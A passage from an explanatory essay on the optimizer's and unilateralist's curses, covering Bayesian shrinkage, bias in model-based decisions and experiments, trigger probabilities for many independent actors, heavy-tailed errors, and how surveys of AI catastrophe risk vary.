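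The proof requires that the estimate of the best option's value is not too low on average, a condition that matters for decisions based on fitted models. The errors don't have to be independent or normal, and the estimates don't have to be equally accurate.

### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's example of three options that are all worth zero, with independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 sd, the average of the highest of three errors. Real options usually differ in value, and the effect is smaller when they do, because errors change the ranking less often. The 2006 paper made this reduction look much larger than it is. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* *The Optimizer's Curse*, replaced the figures for three options with equally spaced true values after a reader found a mistake:

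| Spacing between true values, in sd of the errors | Expected disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |

With options spaced 1 standard deviation apart, the analyst chooses the best option almost three times in four but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations on average.

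Smith and Winkler blame an error in their simulation, without describing it. The printed figures agree to within about 0.01 with a different quantity, the average gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the *best* option, which is not always the chosen one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of randomised experiments, show how the two quantities are related:

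disappointment = (highest estimate − best true value) + (best true value − true value of the chosen option)

The last bracket is the *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the best option. At a spacing of 1 sd, the highest estimate is on average 0.22 sd above the best true value, and regret adds another 0.32 sd. At 2 sd, regret accounts for about three quarters of the disappointment.

### A good choice with a bad estimate

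If the estimates are equally noisy and the analyst has no prior reason to favour any option, no choice does better on average than the option with the highest estimate, though another option may turn out to be better. The curse therefore affects the estimate rather than the choice, as Gelman noted. An analyst who has to choose one of three similar options, and will never use the estimates again, can ignore it.

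The overestimate does harm when someone uses it for another purpose, such as deciding whether the best of ten projects is worth its cost. If all ten are worth slightly less than they cost, a company should reject them all, but it will probably go ahead with the one that has the highest estimate.

Overestimates also accumulate in plans that contain many choices. Gelman gives the example of a decision tree in which a company will face one of many situations and choose between two options in each. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely situations, the two options are always equally good, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of $10 million. The higher of each pair of estimates is $5.6 million too high on average. Averaging the hundred higher estimates reduces the random error to less than $1 million but does not reduce the $5.6 million bias, so the estimated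 value of the whole plan looks precise but is far too high. In a 2007 paper, Gelman, Rogard and Lu tested two corrections for such trees, one of them a Bayesian method similar to Smith and Winkler's.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Suppose the true values of comparable projects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate has a normal error with standard deviation σ. Once the analyst has seen the estimate, the probability density of a possible true value v is proportional to

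exp(−(v − m)²/(2τ²)) × exp(−(estimate − v)²/(2σ²))

The first factor measures how common such projects are, and the second how likely such a project is to produce this estimate. Their product is another normal curve, with its peak where (v − m)/τ² = (estimate − v)/σ². Solving for v gives the *posterior mean*, the average true value of projects with this estimate:

posterior mean = α × estimate + (1 − α) × m, where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

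Moving each estimate towards the prior mean is called *shrinkage*. If the errors are as large as the real differences between projects, the weight α on each estimate is one half, and the analyst should move the estimate halfway towards the prior mean. If the errors are twice as large, α is only 0.2.

Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean causes no expected disappointment. All the estimates together determine which option is chosen, and the expected true value of that option, given those estimates, is by definition its posterior mean. This holds for every set of estimates, so it also holds on average.

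*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that, for any set of estimates, the option with the highest posterior mean is worth at least as much on average as the option with the highest raw estimate. These can be different options only if the analyst adjusts some estimates by a different rule than others, usually because some are noisier. If the options share a prior and their estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage applies the same rule to every estimate and preserves their order.

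Suppose a company's past projects were worth $20 million on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and it has to choose between a speculative project and a familiar one (amounts in $ million):

| | Speculative project | Familiar project |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 50 | 38 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 20 | 5 |
| α | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Posterior mean | 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 26 | 20 + 0.8 × 18 = 34.4 |

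The speculative project has the higher estimate, but the company should choose the familiar one. The speculative project still has about a one-in-five chance of being the better one. The company should be indifferent between them if the speculative project's estimate were $92 million.

### Where the prior comes from

This remedy depends on knowing m, τ and σ. A company with a long record of similar projects may have a fair idea of them, but for a new kind of charity or an untested technology they may be little more than guesses. If τ, the typical variation in projects' true values, is more than about $23 million instead of $10 million, the speculative project in the table is the better choice. Analysts who disagree about τ can therefore recommend different projects from the same two estimates.

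The proof that posterior means don't disappoint shows only that analysts should expect no disappointment by their own calculations, whatever prior they use. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that their estimates will be right on average in practice only if their prior matches the actual distribution of true values.

A very wide prior makes α nearly 1, so the posterior means are almost the same as the raw estimates, which, by the theorem, are too high for the winner. The two results are consistent because errors rarely affect the ranking if true values really do vary that widely. For N similar options, the average disappointment from using raw estimates is σ²/√(τ² + σ²) times the average highest of N errors, measured in standard deviations. With twenty projects and an error standard deviation of $10 million, the average disappointment is $13.2 million if true values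 have a standard deviation of $10 million, but only $1.9 million if theirs is $100 million. If an analyst adopts the wide prior out of ignorance when the true standard deviation is $10 million, the average disappointment will be nearly $13.2 million.

Defenders of shrinkage can reply that an analyst who uses the raw estimates to avoid choosing a prior is in effect assuming that τ is infinite, which is usually less plausible than any figure the analyst would have guessed. Refusing to put numbers on uncertain options doesn't avoid the curse either, because an analyst who instead picks the option that looks good from the most points of view is still choosing the highest of several noisy scores.

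A rough prior can also remove much of the bias. Suppose ten speculative projects have errors of $20 million, and their true values vary by $10 million around a known average. The highest raw estimate is $27.5 million too high on average. An analyst who assumes that true values vary by $20 million will shrink the estimate too little, but will still reduce the overestimate to about $10 million. If the analyst assumes $5 million instead, the adjusted estimate will be about $5 million too low. So a prior whose spread is wrong by a factor of two still corrects the estimate much better than no prior, although it may not be accurate enough to rank a speculative project against a familiar one.

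Sometimes the prior can be estimated from the estimates, a method known as *empirical Bayes*. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ². Twenty estimates with a standard deviation of 14.1 and a known σ of 10 therefore suggest that τ² is about 200 − 100 = 100, so τ is about 10. Berman and colleagues use this method to shrink each result towards the average of all the results. They warn that the estimate of τ is unreliable when there are few options, and that an option far better than the rest may be valued too low.

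Empirical Bayes also requires σ. In an experiment, the variation between participants reveals it. For speculative projects nobody may know it, and nearly the same spread of estimates could come from a σ of 13 and a τ of 5, which would reduce α from 0.5 to 0.13. The method therefore helps least with the options that provoke the dispute. (The formulas also assume normal distributions, and heavier tails change them considerably.)

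GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, has relied mostly on judgement to adjust its estimates. It multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for intestinal worms by 0.13, because the evidence comes largely from follow-ups to a single experiment. It looked for a general correction for the optimizer's curse but found none it considered promising. If 0.13 is about the right amount of shrinkage, the adjusted estimate is roughly a posterior mean, which already allows for selection, so deworming needs no further correction for having come out ahead of other programmes.

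An analyst who has two independent estimates of every option can correct the final figure without a prior, by choosing an option with one set of estimates and valuing it with the other. The errors in the second set didn't influence the choice, so they still average zero for the chosen option. Machine-learning researchers do this when they select a model on one part of their data and test it on another. The disadvantage is that the choice uses only some of the evidence, so it is more likely to be wrong.

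### Decisions based on fitted models

Splitting the data works only if the second set of estimates is unbiased. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, argue that this condition often fails when a computer tailors decisions to individuals. Nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a different treatment, so researchers often fit a model to past data, use it to find the best treatment for each patient and then estimate the benefit from a model's predictions too.

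The researchers searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that had estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. A language model screened 875 titles and abstracts, and they read the 111 papers that remained. Of the 55 that qualified, 53 used a model's predictions to measure the improvement, and 35 of those used exactly the same model that had produced the decision. Many defended the result by pointing out that their model predicted accurately or that its estimates were stable.

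To see how large the bias could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to 43 locations in the United States. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the sum of one part that depended on the refugee and another that depended on the location. No refugee was especially suited to any location, so as long as every location was full, moving people around could not change the expected number in work. The estimated gains in employment from a published assignment method were still around 60 percent. Published studies of real refugee data report gains of 22 to 75 percent.

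The simulation shows that the method can report a large gain when there is none, but not that the published gains are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the refugee research teams produced new estimates of the gains that don't rely on a model's predictions.

A stylised example from the paper shows why a second sample may not help. Suppose a treatment's benefit rises in proportion to the dose until it reaches 100 at 99 percent of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the maximum. A straight line through zero fits well, with a typical error of about 6 over all doses. But the line keeps rising, so an optimiser that uses it will recommend the maximum dose and predict a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit is zero. Fresh data would produce the same line and the same false prediction, because the optimiser has selected a systematic error and splitting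 the data removes only random ones.

More flexible models can have the same problem. Researchers *regularise* such models to keep their estimates stable, pulling poorly supported effects towards zero. This is a kind of shrinkage, and it usually improves predictions for ordinary cases. But it can also bias predictions for rare combinations of person and treatment in the same direction in every sample, and an optimiser can select those combinations.

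When past assignments were random with known probabilities, Bastani and colleagues prefer to use only the people who happened to receive what the new policy would have given them. They weight each person by the inverse of the probability of that assignment. The estimate is unbiased if the researchers developed the policy on separate data. With 43 locations, however, few refugees will have gone to the recommended one by chance, so the estimate is very noisy.

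### When correcting pays in experiments

A randomised experiment that compares a few versions of something, such as a web page, avoids the problem of biased models because each version's average result is an unbiased estimate. Only random error is left to correct. Berman and colleagues simulated two-version experiments with 20 to 100 participants and showed that whether a correction is worthwhile depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

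Suppose 100 participants are split equally between two versions, and the better version improves results by 0.2 of the standard deviation between participants. Berman and colleagues' formula implies that an experimenter who picks the version with the higher average will choose the worse one 16 percent of the time. If the experimenter uses only half the data to choose, this rises to 24 percent. With all the data, the winner's average is too high by about 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter of the real difference between the versions. An experimenter who only needs to choose should therefore use all the data and leave the averages uncorrected, but one who has to forecast the winner's results has good reason to correct them.

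The simulations support using *cross-fitting* to remove bias from that forecast when the versions differ by up to half a standard deviation. The experimenter splits the data in two, chooses a winner with each half, estimates its value with the other half and averages the two estimates. When the versions differ by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected average does best by every measure, because the better version nearly always wins, which leaves little bias to remove.

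Berman and colleagues also ran simulations modelled on Optimizely, a commercial platform for testing websites, where many changes have little or no effect. Cross-fitting again removed bias well, while Bayesian shrinkage gave the smallest average squared error. The raw averages were still the best guide to choosing a version. A company can therefore pick the version with the highest raw average and use a corrected figure in its budget.

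The two steps are harder to separate when the company already has a well-tested version and must decide whether a new one is enough of an improvement to justify the cost of switching. The raw average of the best new version then makes switching look too attractive. But corrections tend to make the estimate more variable, and Berman and colleagues warn that the company may then be unable to tell whether the new version is better at all.

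## The unilateralist's curse and the number of actors

A company deciding whether its best new web page justifies the cost of switching compares the highest of several estimates with a fixed threshold. Nations deciding whether to cool the planet do much the same, except that each nation has its own estimate and can act on it.

### The trigger probability

Bostrom and colleagues model N actors who can each take an action with true value V\*. Each actor's estimate is V\* plus an error, and the errors are independent draws from one distribution. As before, F(x) is the chance that an error is at most x. The actors are *naive*, meaning that each acts if its own estimate is above zero, without considering what it would imply if no other actor's estimate were. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* accepts the formal result but stresses that it depends on this naivety, since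 rational actors would allow for being the one who decides.

Suppose the action is harmful, so that V\* is negative. An actor takes it only if the error is larger than −V\*, the distance from the true value up to zero. This gives the chance that the action happens in three steps:

- One actor wrongly favours the action with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), and declines with probability F(−V\*).
- All N actors decline with probability F(−V\*)ᴺ, because their errors are independent.
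- At least one actor goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ, which is the same as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The *trigger probability* is the chance that any one nation acts. Suppose the cooling is worth −10 billion dollars and the nations' errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 billion dollars. A nation then acts only if it overrates the project by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16 percent of the time.

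| Nations able to act | Chance that at least one acts | Added by the last nation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 15.9 |
| 2 | 29% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 11.2 |
| 4 | 50% | 9.4 |
| 5 | 58% | 7.9 |
| 10 | 82% | 3.4 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.6 |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50 percent with four actors. It is actually 49.9 percent with four and passes 50 with five, but the difference is too small to affect their argument. If ten separate proposals as bad as this one came up, a single nation would carry out one or two of them on average, while five nations acting independently would carry out nearly six.

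The last column shows how much the Nth nation adds to the trigger probability. That nation makes a difference only if the other N − 1 have all declined, which has probability (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, and it then acts with probability p, so it adds p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The first few nations add the most, because among twenty, somebody else has nearly always acted already. Persuading one of two nations to give up its aerosol programme lowers the trigger probability by 13 points, while persuading one of twenty lowers it by less than a point.

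Better estimates would help a large group more than excluding a few nations would. If all twenty nations halved their errors, a loss of 10 billion would be two standard deviations below zero instead of one, and the probability that at least one nation acts would fall from 97 to 37 percent. The group would have to shrink to two nations to get the probability that low without better estimates.

### Worse actions and larger groups

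The more harmful the action, the more actors it takes to make it likely. For small p, the trigger probability reaches 50 percent at roughly 0.69/p actors:

| True value of the action | Chance that one actor favours it | Actors needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 sd | 15.9% | 5 |
| −2 sd | 2.3% | 31 |
| −3 sd | 0.13% | about 510 |

A group of twenty nations is therefore fairly safe from an action worth −3 sd, with a trigger probability under 3 percent. But if Armstrong is right that most cities could afford to spray sulphates, the relevant number could be in the thousands, and a thousand independent cities would trigger even this action about 74 percent of the time. (This takes the normal distribution seriously three sd from its centre, where real errors may be a good deal more common.)

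In a note to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the trigger probability climbs towards 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the action's harm exceeds it. In that case, nobody can make a large enough mistake to act. The bidders in the oil example could never be wrong by more than $10 million, so actors with errors like theirs would never take an action worth −$11 million, however many there were.

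Caution built into the estimates lowers the risk, but the risk still grows with the number of actors. Suppose that every nation's assessors underrate projects by half a standard deviation on average. A single nation then goes ahead with the cooling only 7 percent of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 29 percent with five nations, about the same as with two unbiased nations, and 75 percent with twenty. In another note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues say that a pessimistic bias and the curse might sometimes roughly balance, but they think such cases may be rare. They treat optimistic bias as a separate problem from the curse, because it raises the risk even when there is only one assessor.

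N can be hard to know. Until the late 1970s, people thought that only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four had kept it secret. Then the staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it, arguing that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A count of four possible actors would have left out everyone who could work out the secret for themselves.

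The opposite mistake is to count people whose decisions don't settle the outcome. Armstrong describes a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Many competitors are running similar searches, but the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because doing so only starts further tests, which are meant to catch dangerous drugs before they reach the market.

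### Errors that the actors share

These figures depend a good deal on the nations' errors being independent. Suppose that half the variance of each nation's error comes from a climate model that they all use. For simplicity, let the shared error be either +0.71 sd or −0.71 sd, with equal chances, and let each nation also have a private normal error with a standard deviation of 0.71 sd. The total error is as large as before, since 0.71² + 0.71² is about 1. The cooling is again worth −1 sd.

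If the climate model overstates the project's value, a nation favours the project when its private error exceeds 0.29 sd. Each nation then has a 34 percent chance of favouring it, and the chance that at least one of the five acts is 87 percent. If the model understates the value, the private error has to exceed 1.71 sd. Each nation then has a less than 1 percent chance of favouring the project, and the chance that at least one acts is 4 percent. Averaged over the two cases, the chance that at least one nation acts is about 46 percent, compared with 58 percent when the nations' errors are independent.

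The difference is larger for bigger groups. With twenty nations, at least one is almost certain to act if the model is too optimistic, but the chance is only 15 percent if it is too pessimistic. The overall probability is 57 percent, compared with 97 percent for twenty independent nations. A normally distributed shared error of the same size gives 41 percent for five nations and 65 percent for twenty.

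Sharing a climate model therefore lowers the trigger probability without making any nation more reliable. The nations' mistakes coincide more often, so more of those mistakes involve projects that another nation would have launched anyway.

### What carries over from the other two curses

The distribution of the highest error is the same whether the estimates come from oil companies, nations or a single analyst comparing equally good projects.

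The unilateralist's curse involves no price that an actor can adjust. An oil company that suspects it has overestimated a tract can bid $10 million less, and if it still wins, the lower price makes up for the error. A nation considering whether to cool the planet can be more careful only by requiring a higher estimate before it acts, and so acting less often.

The threshold an estimate must pass is also different. In an auction, a company with a badly inflated estimate wins nothing if a rival's is even more inflated. In the unilateral case, an actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero, however many other actors there are and whatever they think. This is also why the choice itself goes wrong, which needn't happen when an analyst chooses among several equally good projects.

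A careful bidder among naive ones protects itself by declining to overpay and leaving the losses to the others, but a careful nation can't avoid the harm this way because the cooler climate affects every nation. If one of the five nations resolves never to act, the probability that some nation acts falls from 58 to 50 percent, and if another nation does act, the careful nation suffers as much as it would have otherwise.

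Auction bidders seek their own profit, but the unilateralist's curse does not require selfishness, and making the actors more altruistic would not remove it. Selfish actors add a separate problem, a conflict of interest, which can cause harm without any error. For example, a nation might correctly judge that cooling would help its own farmers and go ahead even though it would harm the world.

The curse can also arise when others can undo the action, but Bostrom and colleagues expect it to be milder. The actors may waste resources on reversals or repeatedly undo each other's work, and some of the harm may happen before anyone notices.

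### Austin's rabbits

Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether The Progressive made a mistake. Their clearer example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported about two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". The National Museum of Australia says that rabbits spread over almost the whole continent within 50 years, and that the feral population is now 150 million or more.

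Genetic evidence supports the idea that one man's decision was enough to start the rabbit invasion of Australia. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared the genes of 187 rabbits from Australia, New Zealand, Britain, France and several domestic breeds. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single group that spanned thousands of kilometres. The group's closest British relatives came from the south-west of England, where Austin's family had caught his rabbits, and its genetic diversity declined with distance from his estate. An earlier genetic study had concluded that the invasive rabbits came from several introductions, but Alves and colleagues reply that it had not sampled the European and domestic populations needed to tell the introductions apart.

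The case fits the model much less well in other respects. Many others had introduced rabbits of one kind or another before Austin did. Bostrom and colleagues say that many people were in a position to introduce wild rabbits before him, which makes it sound as though the others had decided against it. Alves and colleagues cite records of more than 90 importations to the mainland before 1859, at least 30 percent of them releases into the wild. A newspaper advertisement quoted by the State Library of South Australia offered 100 rabbits for sale in Adelaide in 1841. The Australian National University names another landowner, Thomas Holt, who imported rabbits for sport. Austin's neighbours did not object to his rabbits either. According to a book extract from Penguin, other English settlers applauded the rabbits' appearance, and landowners and labourers carried them home in baskets, hoping they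 would multiply.

This looks more like a large shared error than one unusually optimistic estimate among many pessimistic ones, since a vote among landowners would probably have approved the rabbits. Austin's optimism was also fairly reasonable given what he knew. People had been bringing rabbits to Australia for seventy years, and they had either died out or stayed near where they were released.

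Ancestry probably set Austin's rabbits apart. The earlier imports were mostly domestic animals, some tame and floppy-eared, while his were a mix of wild and domestic stock. Alves and colleagues grant that new pastures and the killing of predators may have made the land easier to invade, but argue that if this had been the main cause, several local populations should have spread, and only one did.

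The number of actors still mattered, but in a slightly different way from the model. Each release could bring in a strain able to live wild, so the chance that at least one would turn into a plague rose with the number of releases. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ also applies here, if p is the chance that a given release becomes invasive. But the randomness came from the rabbits rather than the settlers' judgement, and the risk would have grown in the same way if every settler had made the same estimate. The case shows that one person can impose a lasting loss on a continent, but it is poor evidence that disagreement among well-meaning assessors caused the loss. It also can't show how often such decisions go badly, because people remember it for its bad outcome.

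### Developers of AI systems

Armstrong names future AI as a field where the curse deserves attention, because AI is new and lightly regulated and might cause rare but extreme disasters. If the action is releasing a particular kind of AI system, N is the number of developers able to release one, V\* is the release's value to the world, and the error is how far a developer misjudges the release's benefits and dangers.

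The curse applies most closely when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that this decision is irreversible, so the first developer to publish decides for the others. It also considers sharing models valuable in most cases. If so, V\* is usually positive and the curse concerns the exceptions, such as a model that would help people build biological weapons. N rises as more developers become able to build such a model. If their errors are independent, at least one of five developers would release a model worth −2 sd about 11 percent of the time, and at least one of thirty-one would do so about half the time.

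Developers who rely on the same published safety tests share some of their errors, which lowers these figures. Other features of the industry probably raise them. *Democratising AI* (2023) raises the concern that fierce competition and large financial incentives lead developers to make rash release decisions. This rashness would increase p for each developer and would be a problem even if there were only one. The pool of developers may also lean towards optimism. Bostrom and colleagues note that some actors are unable to take an action only because they judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means. If that has happened with AI, the most sceptical assessors are missing from N, and the remaining estimates are too high on average even before anyone selects the highest.

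## Errors with heavy tails and estimates wrong by factors of ten

The chance that one of a thousand cities sprays sulphates, or that one of thirty-one developers releases a dangerous model, depends on how often people make very large errors. Under a normal distribution, such errors are extremely rare. That is reasonable when an error is the sum of many small, independent mistakes, but a single mistake, such as confusing two units or leaving out the one process that matters, can also make an assessment badly wrong. A distribution has *heavy tails* if very large errors, though still uncommon, are much more common than under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

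### How fast the highest error grows

If errors are normal, the highest of N grows roughly like √(2 ln N), because it tends to be near the level x that a single error exceeds about one time in N. The same reasoning gives faster growth for two other types of error:

- An exponential error exceeds x with probability e^(−x). Setting this equal to 1/N gives x = ln N.
- A Pareto error exceeds x with probability 1/xᵃ, where a is the *tail exponent*. Setting this equal to 1/N gives x = N^(1/a), a power of N.

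If the tail exponent is 3, an error twice as large is eight times rarer, however large the error already is. Normal errors above 2 standard deviations are about seven times rarer than those above 1, but those above 4 are about 700 times rarer than those above 2.

The table compares the average overshoot of the highest estimate for the three families of errors. The exponential and Pareto errors are shifted to average zero, and all values are in standard deviations.

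| Number of independent estimates | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Pareto errors (exponent 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.60 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |

With five estimates the choice of distribution hardly matters, and the Pareto errors even give the smallest overshoot. With a thousand, they give more than four times the overshoot of normal errors. Limiting the number of actors therefore achieves more when tails are heavy. To halve the overshoot, a group of a thousand would have to shrink to about twelve if errors are normal, but only to about 170 if they follow this Pareto distribution. (With a tail exponent of 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite and can't serve as a unit at all.)

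### Fewer moderate mistakes and more huge ones

Heavy tails don't make every kind of mistake more likely. The *Student-t distribution* with 3 degrees of freedom is symmetric and bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails thin out like those of a Pareto distribution with exponent 3. If we scale it to the same standard deviation as a normal distribution, the chance that an error exceeds k sd is

1/2 − (1/π) × (arctan k + k/(1 + k²))

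For k = 1 this is 9 percent, compared with 16 percent for a normal error. A few huge errors account for much of the variance, so the other errors have to be smaller to keep the standard deviation the same. The two distributions give equal chances at about 2.1 sd, and beyond that the heavy-tailed errors are more common:

| True value of the action | One actor favours it: normal | One actor favours it: Student-t | At least one of twenty acts: normal | At least one of twenty acts: Student-t |
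|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 sd | 16% | 9% | 97% | 85% |
| −2 sd | 2.3% | 2.0% | 37% | 34% |
| −3 sd | 0.13% | 0.69% | 2.7% | 13% |
| −4 sd | 0.003% | 0.31% | 0.06% | 6% |

An actor whose errors follow a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution is less likely than one with normal errors to take a mildly harmful action, but about a hundred times more likely to take one whose true value is −4 standard deviations. For a 50 percent chance that at least one actor takes that action, there would have to be about 22,000 independent actors if errors are normal, but only about 225 if they are Student-t. With a thousand actors and Student-t errors, the chance is 95 percent.

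A good track record is weak evidence against this danger. If an assessor's errors follow the Student-t distribution, there is still a 73 percent chance that none of fifty past assessments was wrong by more than 4 standard deviations. Such a record would look about the same as one with normally distributed errors, or slightly better, because most of the errors would be small.

### Errors in the exponent

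People who estimate a small risk often disagree by a factor. One thinks that a disaster has a chance of one in a hundred and another that it has a chance of one in ten thousand. It then makes more sense to put the error in the exponent:

log₁₀(estimated risk) = log₁₀(true risk) + error

If the error in the base-10 logarithm of the estimated risk is normal with a standard deviation of 1, about two in three estimates lie between a tenth of the true risk and ten times the true risk. If the standard deviation is 0.5, about two in three are within a factor of 3.2 of the true risk.

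Suppose that five AI developers can each release a system that has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each will do so if it estimates the risk at below 1 percent. A developer then releases its system only if its estimate is more than ten times too low, which is an error below −1 on a base-10 log scale. If errors on that scale are independent and normally distributed with an sd of 0.5, each developer makes such an error 2.3 percent of the time, and at least one of the five releases its system in 11 percent of cases. With an sd of 1, these figures rise to 16 percent and 58 percent. The lowest of the five estimates is on average 1.16 sd too low on the log scale, which turns a risk of 10 percent into 2.6 percent with the smaller sd and 0.7 percent with the larger one.

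This model can't be quite right, because it sometimes produces estimates above 100 percent. Putting the error in the logarithm of the odds avoids this and changes the results only a little, to 9 and 55 percent.

An estimate that is unbiased on a log scale is not unbiased as a probability. If the true risk is 1 percent, and one assessor puts it ten times too low and another ten times too high, their errors in the exponent cancel. But their estimates are 0.1 and 10 percent, which average 5.05 percent, about five times the true risk. For normal errors with standard deviation s in the exponent, the average estimate is the true risk multiplied by

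exp((s × ln 10)²/2)

This factor is 1.9 for an sd of 0.5 and about 14 for an sd of 1, as long as the risk is small enough that the 100 percent limit doesn't matter.

The kind of unbiasedness therefore matters. If the developers' estimates are right on average as probabilities, a few very high estimates balance many that are too low, so the typical estimate is below the true risk. In the example with an sd of 0.5, the typical estimate of the 10 percent risk would be a little over 5 percent, and the chance that at least one of the five developers goes ahead would be about a third instead of 11 percent.

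### How far estimates of AI catastrophe differ

The spread of published estimates gives some idea of how large such errors might be. AI Impacts, a research project, repeatedly surveys AI researchers. In 2023, 1,321 of them answered the general version of its question, which asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers running from 0 to 70 percent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who conducted the survey, found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

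The researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. AI Impacts had invited researchers who published at six leading venues in 2023, and about one in ten replied. The survey team warns that it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

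Some current and former employees of those companies have publicly given higher estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50 percent with no stated time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger and Williams could agree about the technology and still give different numbers, because Williams's figure assumes no such intervention.

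Differences in the outcome being estimated matter at least as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" there included outcomes very far from extinction, such as more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and experienced forecasters, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*. Someone who expects AI to take power from humans without killing many of them would give AI Impacts a high probability and the institute a low one.

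The wording can also change what a percentage refers to. A reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, about the institute's expert panel, describes a correction to one of its results. The report had presented 23 percent as a probability, but the figure was the average expert's guess at the share of panelists who would say a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. The discrepancy in the AI Impacts survey is even larger. Portfolio reports that its respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 as the date by which every occupation could be automated.

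The choice of respondents also makes a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event. The audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already, and the adapted question also asked about "unimpeded" AI development.

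If we nevertheless treated all the disagreement in the 2024 survey as error in the exponent, the standard deviation would be about 0.6, since the median was about 10 percent and a quarter of answers were 25 percent or more. If the true risk were 10 percent and five developers with errors of this size each had a threshold of 1 percent, at least one would go ahead about 22 percent of the time. If half the variance instead came from different definitions, assumptions and values, the chance would fall to between 4 and 5 percent. The surveys don't show how much of the variance is error, so we can't tell from them which figure is closer. They also cover the risk from AI as a whole, whereas a developer has to judge how much its own release adds to that risk.

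The lowest answers fit the model badly, since zero has no logarithm. In 2023, at least one researcher in twenty answered zero or close to it. If one in twenty developers thought the same way, a random group of five would have a 23 percent chance of including at least one who did, and that developer would go ahead under any reasonable threshold.

A narrow spread doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. He warns that these are not independent judgments, because the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like were mentioned in 18 percent of the models' explanations. If the surveys are wrong, most of the models are probably wrong in the same direction.

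### Tiny risks and flawed arguments

When someone calculates that a risk is extremely small, the most likely way for the disaster to happen may be that the calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

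A safety report can only give P(X given A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

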